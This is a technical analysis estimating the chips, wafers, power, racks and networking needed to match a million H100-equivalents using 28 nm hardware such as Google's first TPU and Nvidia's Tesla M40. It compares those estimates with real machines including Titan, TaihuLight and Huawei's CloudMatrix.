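Nvidia sold the M40 for training models, and advertised that four of them could train AlexNet, an image-recognition model, in 9.6 hours, compared with five days on a server with two Intel processors (NVIDIA, 2016). AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla M40 & M4 Server Cards* called the M40's graphics chip the company's best for 32-bit arithmetic. The chip has 8 billion transistors on a die of 601 square millimetres, according to TechPowerUp. The M40's peak is 6.84 trillion FP32 operations per second, according to the hardware seller Microway, and its maximum power is 250 W.

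The M40 has no faster mode for shorter numbers, so how many M40s it takes to match an H100 depends on which of the H100's ratings is used. Training has mostly used 16-bit numbers. In BF16, a 16-bit format, the H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second, according to Lockwood's reference notes on the chip, and matching that takes 145 M40s. The H100e uses the 8-bit rating, which raises the count to 289.

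Only 86 dies of this size fit on a wafer, and the defect rate that spoils 20% of TPUs would spoil 33% of M40s, leaving 58 good ones per wafer. Matching the target's 16-bit rating would take 145 million chips, 2.5 million wafers and 36 GW for the chips alone, about 35 times the IT power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. Matching its 8-bit rating would take 289 million chips, 5 million wafers and 72 GW.

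Even these counts are optimistic, because the M40's peak of 6.84 trillion is calculated at its boost speed of 1,112 MHz. At its base speed of 948 MHz, matching an H100's 16-bit rating takes 170 M40s. GPUs of this generation also don't check their internal memory for errors. According to the 2018 account, this made them unusable at Google's scale, which was far smaller than 145 million chips.

Google used Nvidia's K80, an older 28 nm card that checks for errors. With boost mode off, each of the K80's two chips performed 2.8 trillion operations per second, so 353 such chips would match one H100 at 16 bits.

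### Why two chips from the same node differ so much

The TPU does 13 times as many operations per second as the M40 on about half the silicon. It does 24 times as many per square millimetre and 45 times as many per watt of rated power. It has 65,536 multipliers to the M40's 3,072, although the M40's faster clock makes up some of the difference.

The TPU can fit so many multipliers mainly because they are small. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that multiplying two 8-bit integers can take one-sixth of the area and energy of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and that adding them can take 1/38 of the area and 1/13 of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point addition. The M40's 32-bit multipliers are larger still. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of significant binary digits it handles, which is 24 for FP32 and 11 for the usual 16-bit format. A 32-bit multiplier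 would therefore be nearly five times the size of a 16-bit one and almost 30 times the size of the TPU's.

The rest of the difference comes from giving up flexibility. A graphics chip can run almost any calculation, but to do so it has to move numbers in and out of storage for each operation. The M40 also has 192 units for applying textures to surfaces and 96 for writing finished pixels, and none of these units is useful for AI.

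The TPU has about a dozen instructions, and a single one can keep the grid busy for thousands of clock cycles. It has none of the caches, branch prediction or multithreading that help a general-purpose chip handle unpredictable work. Its control circuits take up only 2% of the die.

The P40, a later Nvidia graphics card with an 8-bit mode, helps to separate the effect of the number format from that of the design. It did 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 W. This is nearly seven times as many operations per watt as the M40, because the P40 used shorter numbers and a newer 16 nm process. The 28 nm TPU did 6.5 times as many operations per watt as the P40. The TPU's specialised design therefore more than made up for its older process, although some of its advantage came from having much slower memory.

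That slow memory greatly reduced the TPU's speed in practice. Its peak was 33 times that of a K80 chip, but it ran Google's own mix of programs only about 15 times as fast. On one program, a recurrent network of the kind then common in translation, the two chips ran at the same speed.

### Matching memory bandwidth instead

The TPU reads 34 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with 288 for the M40 and 3,350 for the H100. Matching one H100's bandwidth takes 98 TPUs but only 12 M40s, which reverses their order. Matching the bandwidth of a million H100s would take about 730,000 wafers of TPUs, and their servers would draw 9.5 GW when busy. With M40s, it would take 200,000 wafers, and the chips alone would draw 2.9 GW.

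The TPU has little memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed. To reach its peak, it has to do about 2,700 operations with each byte it reads (peak operations per second divided by bandwidth), whereas the H100 has to do 590. One of Google's most-used programs did 400 operations per byte. At the TPU's bandwidth of 34 gigabytes per second, that limited the program to 13.6 trillion operations per second. It reached 12.3 trillion, or 13% of the TPU's peak.

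Jouppi and colleagues measured six programs that made up 95% of Google's inference work. On average, the programs used 23% of the TPU's peak throughput. Weighting them by how many TPUs ran each kind of program lowers the average to about 12%. Low use also saved little electricity, since the TPU still drew 88% of its full power at 10% load.

The TPU's low memory bandwidth resulted from a hurried design, not a limit of 28 nm technology. Jouppi and colleagues modelled the performance of a TPU with GDDR5, the graphics memory in the K80, which would have raised its bandwidth more than fivefold. The new memory circuits would have enlarged the die by about 10%, but the engineers could have recovered that area by shrinking an oversized buffer. Each chip would have used about 10 W more and run Google's mix of programs 3.2 times as fast as the original, including the time spent communicating with the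 server. The model is fairly trustworthy, since its predictions for the real chip were off by 8% on average.

About 18 of these improved TPUs would match an H100's bandwidth, and 21.5 would match its peak throughput. Matching the target would still take about 160,000 wafers, and the chips would be rated at 1.8 GW in total. GDDR5 is much simpler than the stacked memory in an H100, but the builder would still need a memory factory.

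### Which count applies to which work

Chips for training should mostly be counted by the operations they can perform. Training processes large batches of text together, so a chip uses each weight it reads for thousands of words, and the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights.

Inference has two phases with different hardware demands. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) describes how a model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. In the second phase, called decoding, the model generates its answer and memory bandwidth is the limit, so the chip count based on bandwidth applies.

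As each chip serves more users at once, the number of TPUs needed to match an H100 in decoding falls towards the number based on operations alone. At two operations per byte for each user, an H100 reaches its peak at about 295 users and a TPU at about 1,350. Below 295 users, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and it takes 98 TPUs to match an H100. At 500 users, the H100 is at its peak but the TPU is not, and it takes 58. Above 1,350 users, both chips are at their peak, and it takes 21.5.

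Real services probably stay closer to 98 than this suggests. A chip also has to read stored data about each conversation, which users can't share, so serving more conversations adds to the memory traffic. Grouping many requests together can also slow down responses. Developers using Google's TPU cared more about speed than about reaching the chip's peak, and one of them cut the acceptable response time from 10 to 7 milliseconds. In 2014, some people at Google had expected programs to group enough requests to reach that peak.

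Neither count includes the links between chips. Google's models in 2016 had between 5 million and 100 million weights, so any of them fit in a single TPU's 8 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would need 117 TPUs, compared with 13 H100s. The TPU has no direct links to other TPUs, so all data would have to pass through the servers. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) identifies memory and delays in the links between chips as the main obstacles in decoding, and recommends using fewer chips to shorten the paths between them. Replacing each H100 with dozens of old chips would lengthen those paths.

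A builder without fast memory could try to keep all the weights on the processors. Jouppi and colleagues mention DaDianNao, a research design that stores 36 megabytes of weights on each chip so that a group of chips never has to read external memory. Nobody has manufactured it. A trillion-parameter model would take about 26,500 such chips, and the communication delays between them would be even harder to manage.

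How fast the frontier appears to move also depends on the measure. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips for inference by memory and links as well as operations per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A million H100e of old chips would therefore fall behind faster in running models than its peak rating suggests.

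### The cost of being able to train

The TPU can't train models, though its count of 21.5 would otherwise suit training. Training runs a model forwards, compares its output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change. According to *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020), this takes more computation than inference, and more memory to hold intermediate results for the backward pass. It also needs numbers with a wider range than 8-bit integers offer, a more programmable chip because researchers keep changing their methods, and many chips working on the same model at once.

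One rough estimate uses the first TPU's own 16-bit mode, which runs at a quarter of the normal speed. Google added this mode in case 8 bits proved too few for some models, according to Hot Chips (2019). At 23 trillion operations per second per TPU, it would take 43 TPUs to match an H100's 16-bit rating and 320,000 wafers to reach the target. This is optimistic because 16-bit integers cover a much narrower range than the floating-point numbers used in training, and the chip would still lack the other features.

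Google's later chips are a better guide. TPUv2, from 2017, could train models as well as run them. It used 16-bit floating-point numbers, had about 20 times the first TPU's memory bandwidth, and devoted 13% of its area to links with other chips. These features made it larger and hotter. It did 46 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 280 W, even though it was a 16 nm chip. For TPUv3, Google's engineers improved the layout to fit twice as many grids into 6% more area. TPUv3 did 123 trillion operations per second at 450 W, on a die of about 650 square millimetres.

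Eight TPUv3s match one H100 at 16 bits. Under the scaling method, the same TPUv3 circuits built at 28 nm would take about 1.7 times the area and 1.54 times the energy. If the clock speed stayed the same, matching one H100 would take about 8,800 square millimetres of silicon and 5.6 kW. Each 28 nm TPUv3 would be too large to print as a single chip and would have to be split in two.

On these assumptions, matching the target takes about 240,000 wafers and 5.6 GW for the chips. A cluster that can train would therefore need about 1.5 times as many wafers and 3.5 times as much power as one built from the first TPU. The wafer and power totals would double if the target were based on the H100's 8-bit rating, because TPUv3 has no 8-bit mode. TPUv3 also depends on high-bandwidth memory.

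### How the real chips compare with the scaling estimate

Comparing the M40 with the H100 tests the scaling method fairly directly, because both can do ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without matrix circuits. The H100 does 67 trillion such operations per second, about ten times as many as an M40. Ten M40s draw about 3.5 times as much power as an H100, close to the factor of 4 assumed for energy in the scaling estimate. They contain seven times as much silicon, compared with the 16 times predicted in that estimate.

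Part of the gap in silicon arises because the estimate assumed a clock speed of 755 MHz for 28 nm circuits, while the M40 reaches 1,112 MHz. The test also favours the M40, since much of the H100's die is taken up by matrix circuits and other parts that this kind of arithmetic does not use. The remaining factor of 15, between ten M40s and 145, comes from those matrix circuits and the use of 16-bit numbers, both of which a designer could also include at 28 nm.

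Google's TPU did much the same with 8-bit numbers. It needs 7,100 square millimetres of silicon per H100e, close to the 7,700 that the scaling method gave after allowing for specialisation. The lowest scaling estimate, fewer than 90,000 wafers, also assumed a clock of 1.2 GHz. Jouppi and colleagues thought more careful circuit design might have raised the TPU's clock by 50%, to 1,050 MHz. At that speed, matching the target's peak operations would take about 106,000 wafers. But the faster clock alone would have made almost no difference to Google's programs, because most of them were limited by the speed of memory.

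The TPU's rated power is about 1.6 kW per H100e, well below the 2.8 kW estimated by scaling. The TPU's figure is only 2.3 times the H100's 700 W, roughly the improvement that kevins981 reports for the energy of multiplication alone between 45 nm and 7 nm. A chip that does little except multiply loses less efficiency on an old node. But the H100's 700 W also powers fast memory and links that the TPU lacks, so a TPU with those parts would need more power per H100e.

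| 28 nm chip and basis of comparison | Chips per H100 | Wafers for the target | Rated chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 redrawn by scaling | – | 240,000 | 2.8 GW |
| TPU, 8-bit operations | 21.5 | 160,000 | 1.6 GW |
| TPU, memory bandwidth | 98 | 730,000 | 7.4 GW |
| TPU with GDDR5, operations and bandwidth | 21.5 | 160,000 | 1.8 GW |
| TPUv3 converted to 28 nm, 16-bit operations | 8 | 240,000 | 5.6 GW |
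| M40, H100's 16-bit rating | 145 | 2.5 million | 36 GW |
| M40, H100's 8-bit rating | 289 | 5 million | 72 GW |
| M40, memory bandwidth | 12 | 200,000 | 2.9 GW |

A builder who can design a new chip could plausibly reach the target with 160,000 to 240,000 wafers, about seven to ten times as many as a million H100s require. A builder who could only copy an old graphics chip, such as the M40, would need millions of wafers for training but about 200,000 for decoding, which depends much more on the chip's memory than on its weak arithmetic.

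## From chips to racks and megawatts, checked against real machines

An accelerator needs a server to send it data, a rack, electricity, cooling, and links to other accelerators. Old chips need more of this equipment for the same computing capacity, because each server, rack and cable supports less computing. The estimates below extend the wafer counts for two 28 nm chips to a complete facility that meets the reference target. The low case is Google's first TPU, matched on 8-bit operations. The high case is Nvidia's Tesla M40, matched against the H100's 16-bit rating.

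### Servers

Google's four-TPU server has a power limit of 861 W, including 561 W for the host, the computer with two Intel processors that feeds data to the TPUs. Jouppi and colleagues also list a server with eight K80 chips and a limit of 1,838 W, including 638 W for the host. So a host needs about 600 W whether it serves four small chips or eight large ones.

In the low case, the servers need 4.6 GW, nearly three times the limit of the TPUs alone. Attaching eight TPUs to each host would reduce this to 3.1 GW, if the host could handle them. In the high case, a server with eight M40s and the K80's host would have a power limit of 2,638 W, or 330 W per M40. The 145 million M40s would then need 48 GW.

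The wafer counts so far leave out the host processors. At four TPUs per server, the low case has 5.4 million servers and 10.8 million Intel processors. Each processor is a large die of 662 square millimetres, made at 22 nm. A wafer fits 77 of them, and about 49 would work at the defect rate that spoils 20% of TPUs. The hosts would take about 220,000 wafers in the low case, more than the 160,000 for the TPUs, and about 740,000 in the high case. A sensible builder would design a much smaller host processor, or put the control circuits on the accelerator.

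### Racks, cooling and floor space

Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory switched on in 2012, used 28 nm-generation Nvidia GPUs, so its cabinets are a realistic model for the old hardware. The laboratory's science director expected the machine to draw 9 MW, according to Bio-IT World's *The Tennessee Titan* (2012). The laboratory's computing facility, OLCF, lists 200 cabinets, or 45 kW each.

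At 45 kW per rack, the low case needs 103,000 racks, each with 52 servers and 208 TPUs. The high case needs 1.1 million racks, each with 17 servers and 136 M40s. Equipment of this kind should fit in the racks. According to AnandTech's *Inside the Titan Supercomputer*, Titan had one GPU and one ordinary processor in each of its 18,688 nodes, so an average cabinet held 93 of each.

Cooling mostly determines how much power a rack can draw, and the age of the chips makes little difference. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Chinese machine drew 15.4 MW across 40 water-cooled cabinets, or 384 kW per cabinet. That is more than twice the power of a current Nvidia rack. In ordinary server halls limited to 15 kW per rack, the low case would need 310,000 racks.

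According to OLCF's *Titan Cray XK7*, Titan occupied 4,352 square feet, or about two square metres per cabinet. TaihuLight's cabinets each used far more power, but the machine occupied 605 square metres, so it used only slightly more power per square metre (25 kW, compared with Titan's 22 kW). Newer machines are much denser. China's LineShine uses about 42 MW on 333 square metres, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). At that density, the low case would fit on about four hectares of machine-room floor, compared with 24 at Titan's density.

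Networking, storage and other shared equipment use power on top of what the servers use. Epoch AI puts the servers for the first 110,000 Blackwell processors at Colossus 2 at 210 MW, and total IT power for that stage at 239 MW, 14% more. Adding the same 14% brings the low case to 5.3 GW of IT power and the high case to 54 GW.

All of this electricity turns into heat. At one stage Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. The low case would need about 3,200. By Epoch AI's multipliers, cooling and electrical losses add another 20–40% to power use. Eliminating these losses entirely would save less than 30% of the total, so better cooling can't make up for old chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that computing performance per watt at the leading sites rose by 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, and that almost all of the gain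 came from the chips.

### Linking the chips

Large clusters connect their servers through layers of switches. In a common arrangement called a fat tree, each switch below the top layer uses half of its ports to connect downwards and half to connect upwards. With L layers of switches that have k ports each, the network can connect

N = 2 × (k/2)^L

machines at full speed. With 64-port switches, three layers can connect about 65,000 machines, four layers about 2 million and five layers about 67 million. For each machine, the network needs 2L − 1 switch ports.

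A million H100s with one connection each would need four layers of switches and 7 million switch ports. The 5.4 million servers in the low case would need five layers and 48 million ports, even if the four TPUs in each server shared one connection. The 18 million servers in the high case would need about 160 million ports. Links to weak servers can be slower, but each one still needs a cable, connectors and space in a switch.

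The total amount of data to move also increases. Suppose p chips share the work of multiplying two tables of n by n numbers, the main operation in a neural network. In an efficient arrangement, the chips form a square grid and each computes one square block of the answer. Each chip needs 2n²/√p numbers from the original tables and performs 2n³/p operations. Using four times as many chips therefore cuts each chip's arithmetic to a quarter but only halves the data it must receive. Total traffic grows with √p.

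Replacing each H100 with 21.5 TPUs would thus multiply the traffic by about 4.6, and replacing it with 145 M40s would multiply it by 12. The builder can either pay for a network with that much more capacity or let the chips wait for data. Suppose communication takes 10% of the running time on the H100s, and the cluster of older chips has a network with the same total capacity. With TPUs, communication would take 46% of the original running time, on top of the 90% for arithmetic, so the job would take 1.36 times as long. If the H100s achieved 35% utilisation, the TPUs would achieve 26%. With M40s, the job would take 2.1 times as long and utilisation would fall to 17%. Real systems do some communication and arithmetic at the same time, which would reduce the loss, but uneven delays and chip failures during a run would increase it.

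Far smaller clusters provide some evidence for this. Epoch AI, in an analysis of Huawei's chip plans, says that communication overhead grows when a training run uses tens of thousands of chips, leaving arithmetic circuits idle until data arrives. LineShine's four-layer network has 200,000 ports for only about 22,000 nodes, and the machine's total 8-bit rating is about 20,000 H100e, a fiftieth of the target. One AI weather model ran on 20,000 of these nodes at 65.8% efficiency, or about two-thirds of the speed that perfect scaling would give. The average across the machine's main applications was 84.4%.

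Another Chinese supercomputer, OceanLight, is a closer test of linking many weak chips for AI. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* reports that researchers ran a model with 14.5 trillion parameters on 96,000 of its 14 nm processors. The largest configuration tested had 107,520 processors, with a combined 16-bit performance rating equal to that of about 6,000 H100s. So researchers can link 18 weak chips for every H100 they replace, at least on that scale. The low case would have 200 times as many chips as that configuration, and nearly 50 times as many as Colossus 2.

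A builder could avoid much of this by dividing the facility into separate clusters, each running its own copy of a model. This suits inference, but in a single large training run the chips have to communicate across the whole facility.

### The whole facility

The last column shows Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell processors, for comparison. At 2.5 H100e per processor, each rack provides 180 H100e, so the target takes about 5,600 racks. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the rack's power as 145 kW, or about 810 MW for all 5,600. The table instead uses 850 MW, scaled from Colossus 2.

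| For one million H100e | Low case: first TPU | High case: Tesla M40 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator wafers | 160,000 | 2.5 million | 19,000 |
| Accelerators | 21.5 million | 145 million | 400,000 |
| Server racks | 103,000 | 1.1 million | 5,600 |
| IT power | 5,300 MW | 54,000 MW | 850 MW |
| Facility power | 6,300–7,400 MW | 65,000–76,000 MW | 1,000–1,200 MW |
| Machine-room floor | 24 hectares | 245 hectares | 1.3 hectares |

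The floor areas allow two square metres per rack, plus 14% for shared equipment, and leave out cooling plant, transformers and generators.

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. The low case would need about a third of that total, and the high case would need 3.5 times that total. The high case would need at least six times New York City's peak demand of 11 GW, which makes it impractical. The low case is large but conceivable for a country with a strong grid.

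The first TPU can't train models and has very slow memory. A TPUv3 rebuilt at 28 nm could train them, and its chips would need 5.6 GW to match the target. Adding hosts in the same proportion as in the K80 server, and 14% for shared equipment, brings the total to about 10 GW of IT power. That is probably a better single estimate for a 28 nm training cluster than either column.

These power figures are all capacities. Busy TPU servers draw less than half of their limit, so the low case would typically use around 2.4 GW before cooling. But the table matches peak operations. Making up for the lost utilisation in the example above would take 1.36 times as much of everything in the low case, raising its IT power capacity to 7.2 GW.

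### Two supercomputers from the 28 nm era

TaihuLight went into service in 2016 with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and a peak of 125 petaflops (125 × 10^15 operations per second). It drew 15.4 MW while running Linpack, the linear-equation benchmark that the TOP500 list uses to rank supercomputers.

Sunway TaihuLight is often cited as a 28 nm machine, but the evidence for this is second-hand. When it first topped the Top500 list, Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, reported that the processor's node was undisclosed. Fu and colleagues' description of the chip covers its clock speed, memory and package, but does not give its node. The Next Platform later wrote that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made the chip at 28 nm, but didn't say how it knew.

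The chip's efficiency is at least consistent with it being made at 28 nm. It does slightly more than 10 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt, while the 28 nm M40 does 27 billion 32-bit ones. A 64-bit operation should take two to five times as much energy as a 32-bit one, depending on the multiplier's share of the energy, so a 28 nm chip like the M40 but built for 64-bit work might do 5 to 14 billion per second per watt.

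TaihuLight's figures overstate how much old hardware AI would need, because its rating is for 64-bit arithmetic. Its 125 petaflops equal the 8-bit rating of only 63 H100s, at 243 kW per H100 matched, so reaching the target on that basis would take about 16,000 TaihuLights and 243 GW. Scientists need 64-bit arithmetic for simulations whose small errors would otherwise accumulate, but AI doesn't. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, compared with 24 for a 32-bit one, so by the square rule its multiplier is nearly five times as large, and many times the size of the TPU's 8-bit one. The gain from switching to 8-bit arithmetic would be smaller for the whole chip than for the multipliers, because the memory and wiring wouldn't shrink as much.

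A conversion based on LineShine is probably more realistic, because its processors handle both formats and their 8-bit rating is 16 times their 64-bit rating. If TaihuLight had the same ratio, it would equal about 1,000 H100e at 15 kW each, and the target would need 15 GW. This is between the two cases in the table and 50% more than the 10 GW estimated for a TPUv3 at 28 nm.

Memory bandwidth can be compared without adjusting for number formats. TaihuLight's processors can together read 5,590 terabytes per second, as much as about 1,670 H100s. Matching the target's bandwidth with TaihuLight hardware would therefore take 9.2 GW. The estimate for TPU servers matched on bandwidth was 9.5 GW, so two quite different 28 nm designs with cheap, slow memory need nearly the same power.

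TaihuLight also needs no separate Intel host processors, because each of its own processors has 256 small cores for arithmetic and four larger ones that manage them. But its designers gave each processor only 32 gigabytes of memory and no conventional caches. According to Dongarra, the machine reached 0.3% of its peak performance on HPCG, a benchmark that moves a lot of data for each operation, compared with 0.7% for Oak Ridge's newer Frontier.

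Titan is a closer check on the high case because its GPUs, like the M40, had no matrix circuits. They supplied about 90% of its 27 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic. They did 32-bit arithmetic three times as fast, so together they equalled the 16-bit rating of about 74 H100s. The whole machine drew 9 MW, or about 120 kW per H100 matched, more than double the 54 kW in the high case. Although Titan's GPUs were three years older than the M40 and each had an ordinary processor to itself instead of a quarter of one, the comparison shows that the high case does not exaggerate what it would take to copy graphics chips of that era.

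Titan replaced Jaguar, which used only ordinary processors and drew 7 MW for a peak of 2.3 petaflops. By adding GPUs, Oak Ridge got nearly 12 times that peak for about 30% more electricity.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

China is building AI data centres without access to the best chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C processors and 8,000 of the older 910B, all with dies made at 7 nm. *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power, or 2,100 W per H100e.

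The three largest US sites need between 810 and 1,270 W per H100e. Anthropic's site at Lake Mariner, which uses Google's current TPUs, needs about 720 W, based on Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). Horinger uses 2.5 times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2 and nearly three times as much as Lake Mariner. At Horinger's efficiency, a million H100e would take 2.1 GW.

This ratio partly reflects assumptions about each chip's power, so it isn't an independent measurement. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the buildings' power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips would fill the racks. Their 90% interval for the site's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. At another Huawei site, in Wuhu, Epoch AI cut its estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e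 in one revision while leaving the power almost unchanged, which nearly doubled the watts per H100e.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 provides a better check. It links 384 Ascend 910Cs and uses about 559 kW, according to Tom's Hardware. Each processor is equivalent to 0.76 H100e, so the machine provides 292 H100e at about 1,900 W per H100e. Adding a tenth for shared equipment would give Horinger's figure.

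| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| H100e | 292 | 180 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per H100e | 1,900 W | 810 W |
| H100e per rack | 18 | 180 |

The difference in racks is much larger than the difference in power. The reference target would take 55,000 racks at 18 H100e per rack, about half as many as the low case at 28 nm needs.

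The gap is smaller when the machines are compared on memory, as it was for the M40. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculate that Huawei's machine needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same 16-bit performance, but 1.9 times as much for the same memory bandwidth and 1.2 times for the same memory capacity. They think China can accept the higher power use because it has plenty of electricity and is short of chips.

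Huawei uses a lot of networking hardware to get its weaker chips to work together. Four of the 16 racks hold only switches. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists 336 switch chips alongside the accelerators and 112 more in the switch racks, so the machine has more switch chips than accelerators. The links between racks also need 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 for each accelerator, to convert electrical signals to light and back. In 2022, Nvidia announced a similar system of 256 H100s but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues blame the optical transceivers and the two layers of switches, which made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

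For inference, at least, the investment seems to work. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, ran the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 on the machine. For each unit of rated computing performance, the machine generated more text per second than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. The test allowed up to 50 milliseconds for each token (a word or piece of a word). When they reduced the limit to 15 milliseconds, each accelerator's output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second.

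Training has gone less well. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, note that large clusters of Huawei chips have historically had poor utilisation. They partly blame Huawei's software, which developers describe as unstable and badly documented. A builder with a new 28 nm chip would have to write its own software from scratch.

### From 7 nm back to 28 nm

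Horinger shows that a company can run a large AI site on chips that use more than twice as much power as the best ones, and CloudMatrix shows how much networking this can require. Both lessons should apply at 28 nm, where the chips are weaker still. But the 2.5-fold power penalty doesn't carry over, because Huawei's chips are much closer in density to the H100 than to anything made at 28 nm. Real 7 nm chips have about 4.4 times as many transistors per square millimetre as real 28 nm ones, whereas the H100 has only 1.5 times as many as Nvidia's 7 nm A100.

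Horinger's chips depended on foreign factories. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC made most of the Ascend 910C's dies, which Huawei obtained through another company despite US sanctions, and that the memory came from Korea. Huawei expects to rely much more on SMIC for its next generation, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI projects that another building at Horinger, filled with these newer chips, will add about 37,000 H100e and 135 MW by early 2028. That is about 3,600 W per H100e, considerably more power per H100e than the present site uses, although the projection depends on assumptions about a building still under construction.

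The 7 nm example is least useful for estimating the number of chips. One H100e takes 1.3 Ascend 910Cs but 21.5 first-generation TPUs, so a 28 nm copy of a single CloudMatrix would have to link about 6,300 TPUs instead of 384 processors. Blablová and Rahman say that the training runs Huawei has disclosed used only several thousand of its chips. Matching the rated capacity of 5,000 Ascend 910Cs would take more than 80,000 TPUs, nearly as many chips as OceanLight used for its largest model. The reference target is more than 260 times that capacity.

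## Whether it could be manufactured, paid for and kept running

One large 28 nm factory could make the processors for the low case, Google's first TPU, in about two months, but those for the high case, Nvidia's M40, would take well over two years. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, runs a complex in Tainan, Fab 12A. It produces more than 87,000 wafers a month at 14 and 28 nm, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. The times below assume that all of this output is 28 nm and goes to a single customer.

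| Accelerator | Wafers | Fab 12A alone | All 28 nm factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | 160,000 | 1.8 months | 12 days |
| TPUv3 rebuilt at 28 nm | 240,000 | 2.8 months | 18 days |
| Tesla M40 | 2.5 million | 29 months | 6 months |

The last column is a rough estimate, because neither TSMC nor UMC publishes how many wafers it makes at each node. TSMC earned about $14.5 billion from wafers in the first quarter of 2022, by EmbeddedRelated's count, and around 11% of that came from 28 nm. At $3,000 a wafer, that is about 180,000 wafers a month. UMC, China's SMIC and the other manufacturers together probably make somewhat more than that, so the table uses 400,000 a month for the whole world. The true figure could be 300,000 or 600,000.

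Host processors would add 220,000 wafers in the low case and 740,000 in the high case. With those included, Fab 12A would need 4.4 months in the low case and 37 months in the high case.

These factories already have customers, so a builder who couldn't displace those customers would have to use idle capacity, which seems to exist. PhoneArena, citing a report from Taiwan, says production lines at 28 nm and older are under-used, while those at 7 nm and below run at full capacity. If a quarter of Fab 12A were idle, that quarter could make the TPUs in about seven months, but the M40s would take almost ten years.

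A builder with no factory might equip one with second-hand machines. In 2009, Texas Instruments bought a factory's worth of 300 mm equipment at a steep discount from the bankrupt memory maker Qimonda. But such sales are rare, partly because the big foundries keep their old production lines running. TSMC said in 2019 that it had never closed a factory.

AI companies can't get enough computing capacity. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes Google's chief executive describing the company as "supply constrained". Yet AI companies haven't filled the idle 28 nm lines with AI chips, which suggests that wafers are not the main obstacle.

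### What runs short first

In the low case, assembly is probably the slow step. The builder has to package, test and mount 21.5 million TPUs, then put them into 5.4 million servers. According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped only about 20 million chips between them by late 2025. At the current rate for Google's TPUs, about 800,000 a quarter, 21.5 million would take nearly seven years. The old cards are much simpler, so the work should go faster, but even at a million cards a month it would take 21.5 months, many times longer than making the wafers.

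Memory is less of a problem for these cards. At 8 gigabytes each, they need 172 petabytes in total, about twice as much as a million H100s, but they use the same ordinary memory as PCs and servers. The world makes tens of thousands of petabytes of that a year. The M40s, at 12 gigabytes each, would need about 1,700 petabytes of graphics memory, a more specialised product.

A cluster that can train models is harder to supply. The TPUv3 has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so eight million of them would need 256 petabytes. Epoch AI puts worldwide sales of this memory at about $35 billion in 2025. If the memory costs $15 a gigabyte, those sales amount to 2,300 petabytes, so the cluster would use about six weeks of the world's output.

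Joining the memory to the processors would take longer than making the processors. TSMC's usual method, CoWoS, mounts both on a silicon base that carries signals between them. A TPUv3 rebuilt at 28 nm would have about 1,100 square millimetres of processor silicon and four stacks of memory, so its base would cover about 1,500 square millimetres. Only 28 bases of that size fit on a wafer, so the eight million needed would take about 285,000 wafers. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. The cluster would use all of that capacity for nearly three months, while its processors would take 18 days of the world's 28 nm output.

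A builder with access to the world market runs short of packaging first, then high-bandwidth memory, and processor wafers last. For a builder cut off from that market, the practical choice is a chip with graphics memory, like the improved TPU that Google's engineers modelled, but that design can only run models, not train them.

### CSET's cost model

*AI Chips* (2020), by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the best-known estimate of what old AI chips cost. It covers nodes from 90 nm to 5 nm, and its main result is that leading-node chips are 33 times more cost-effective than trailing-node ones.

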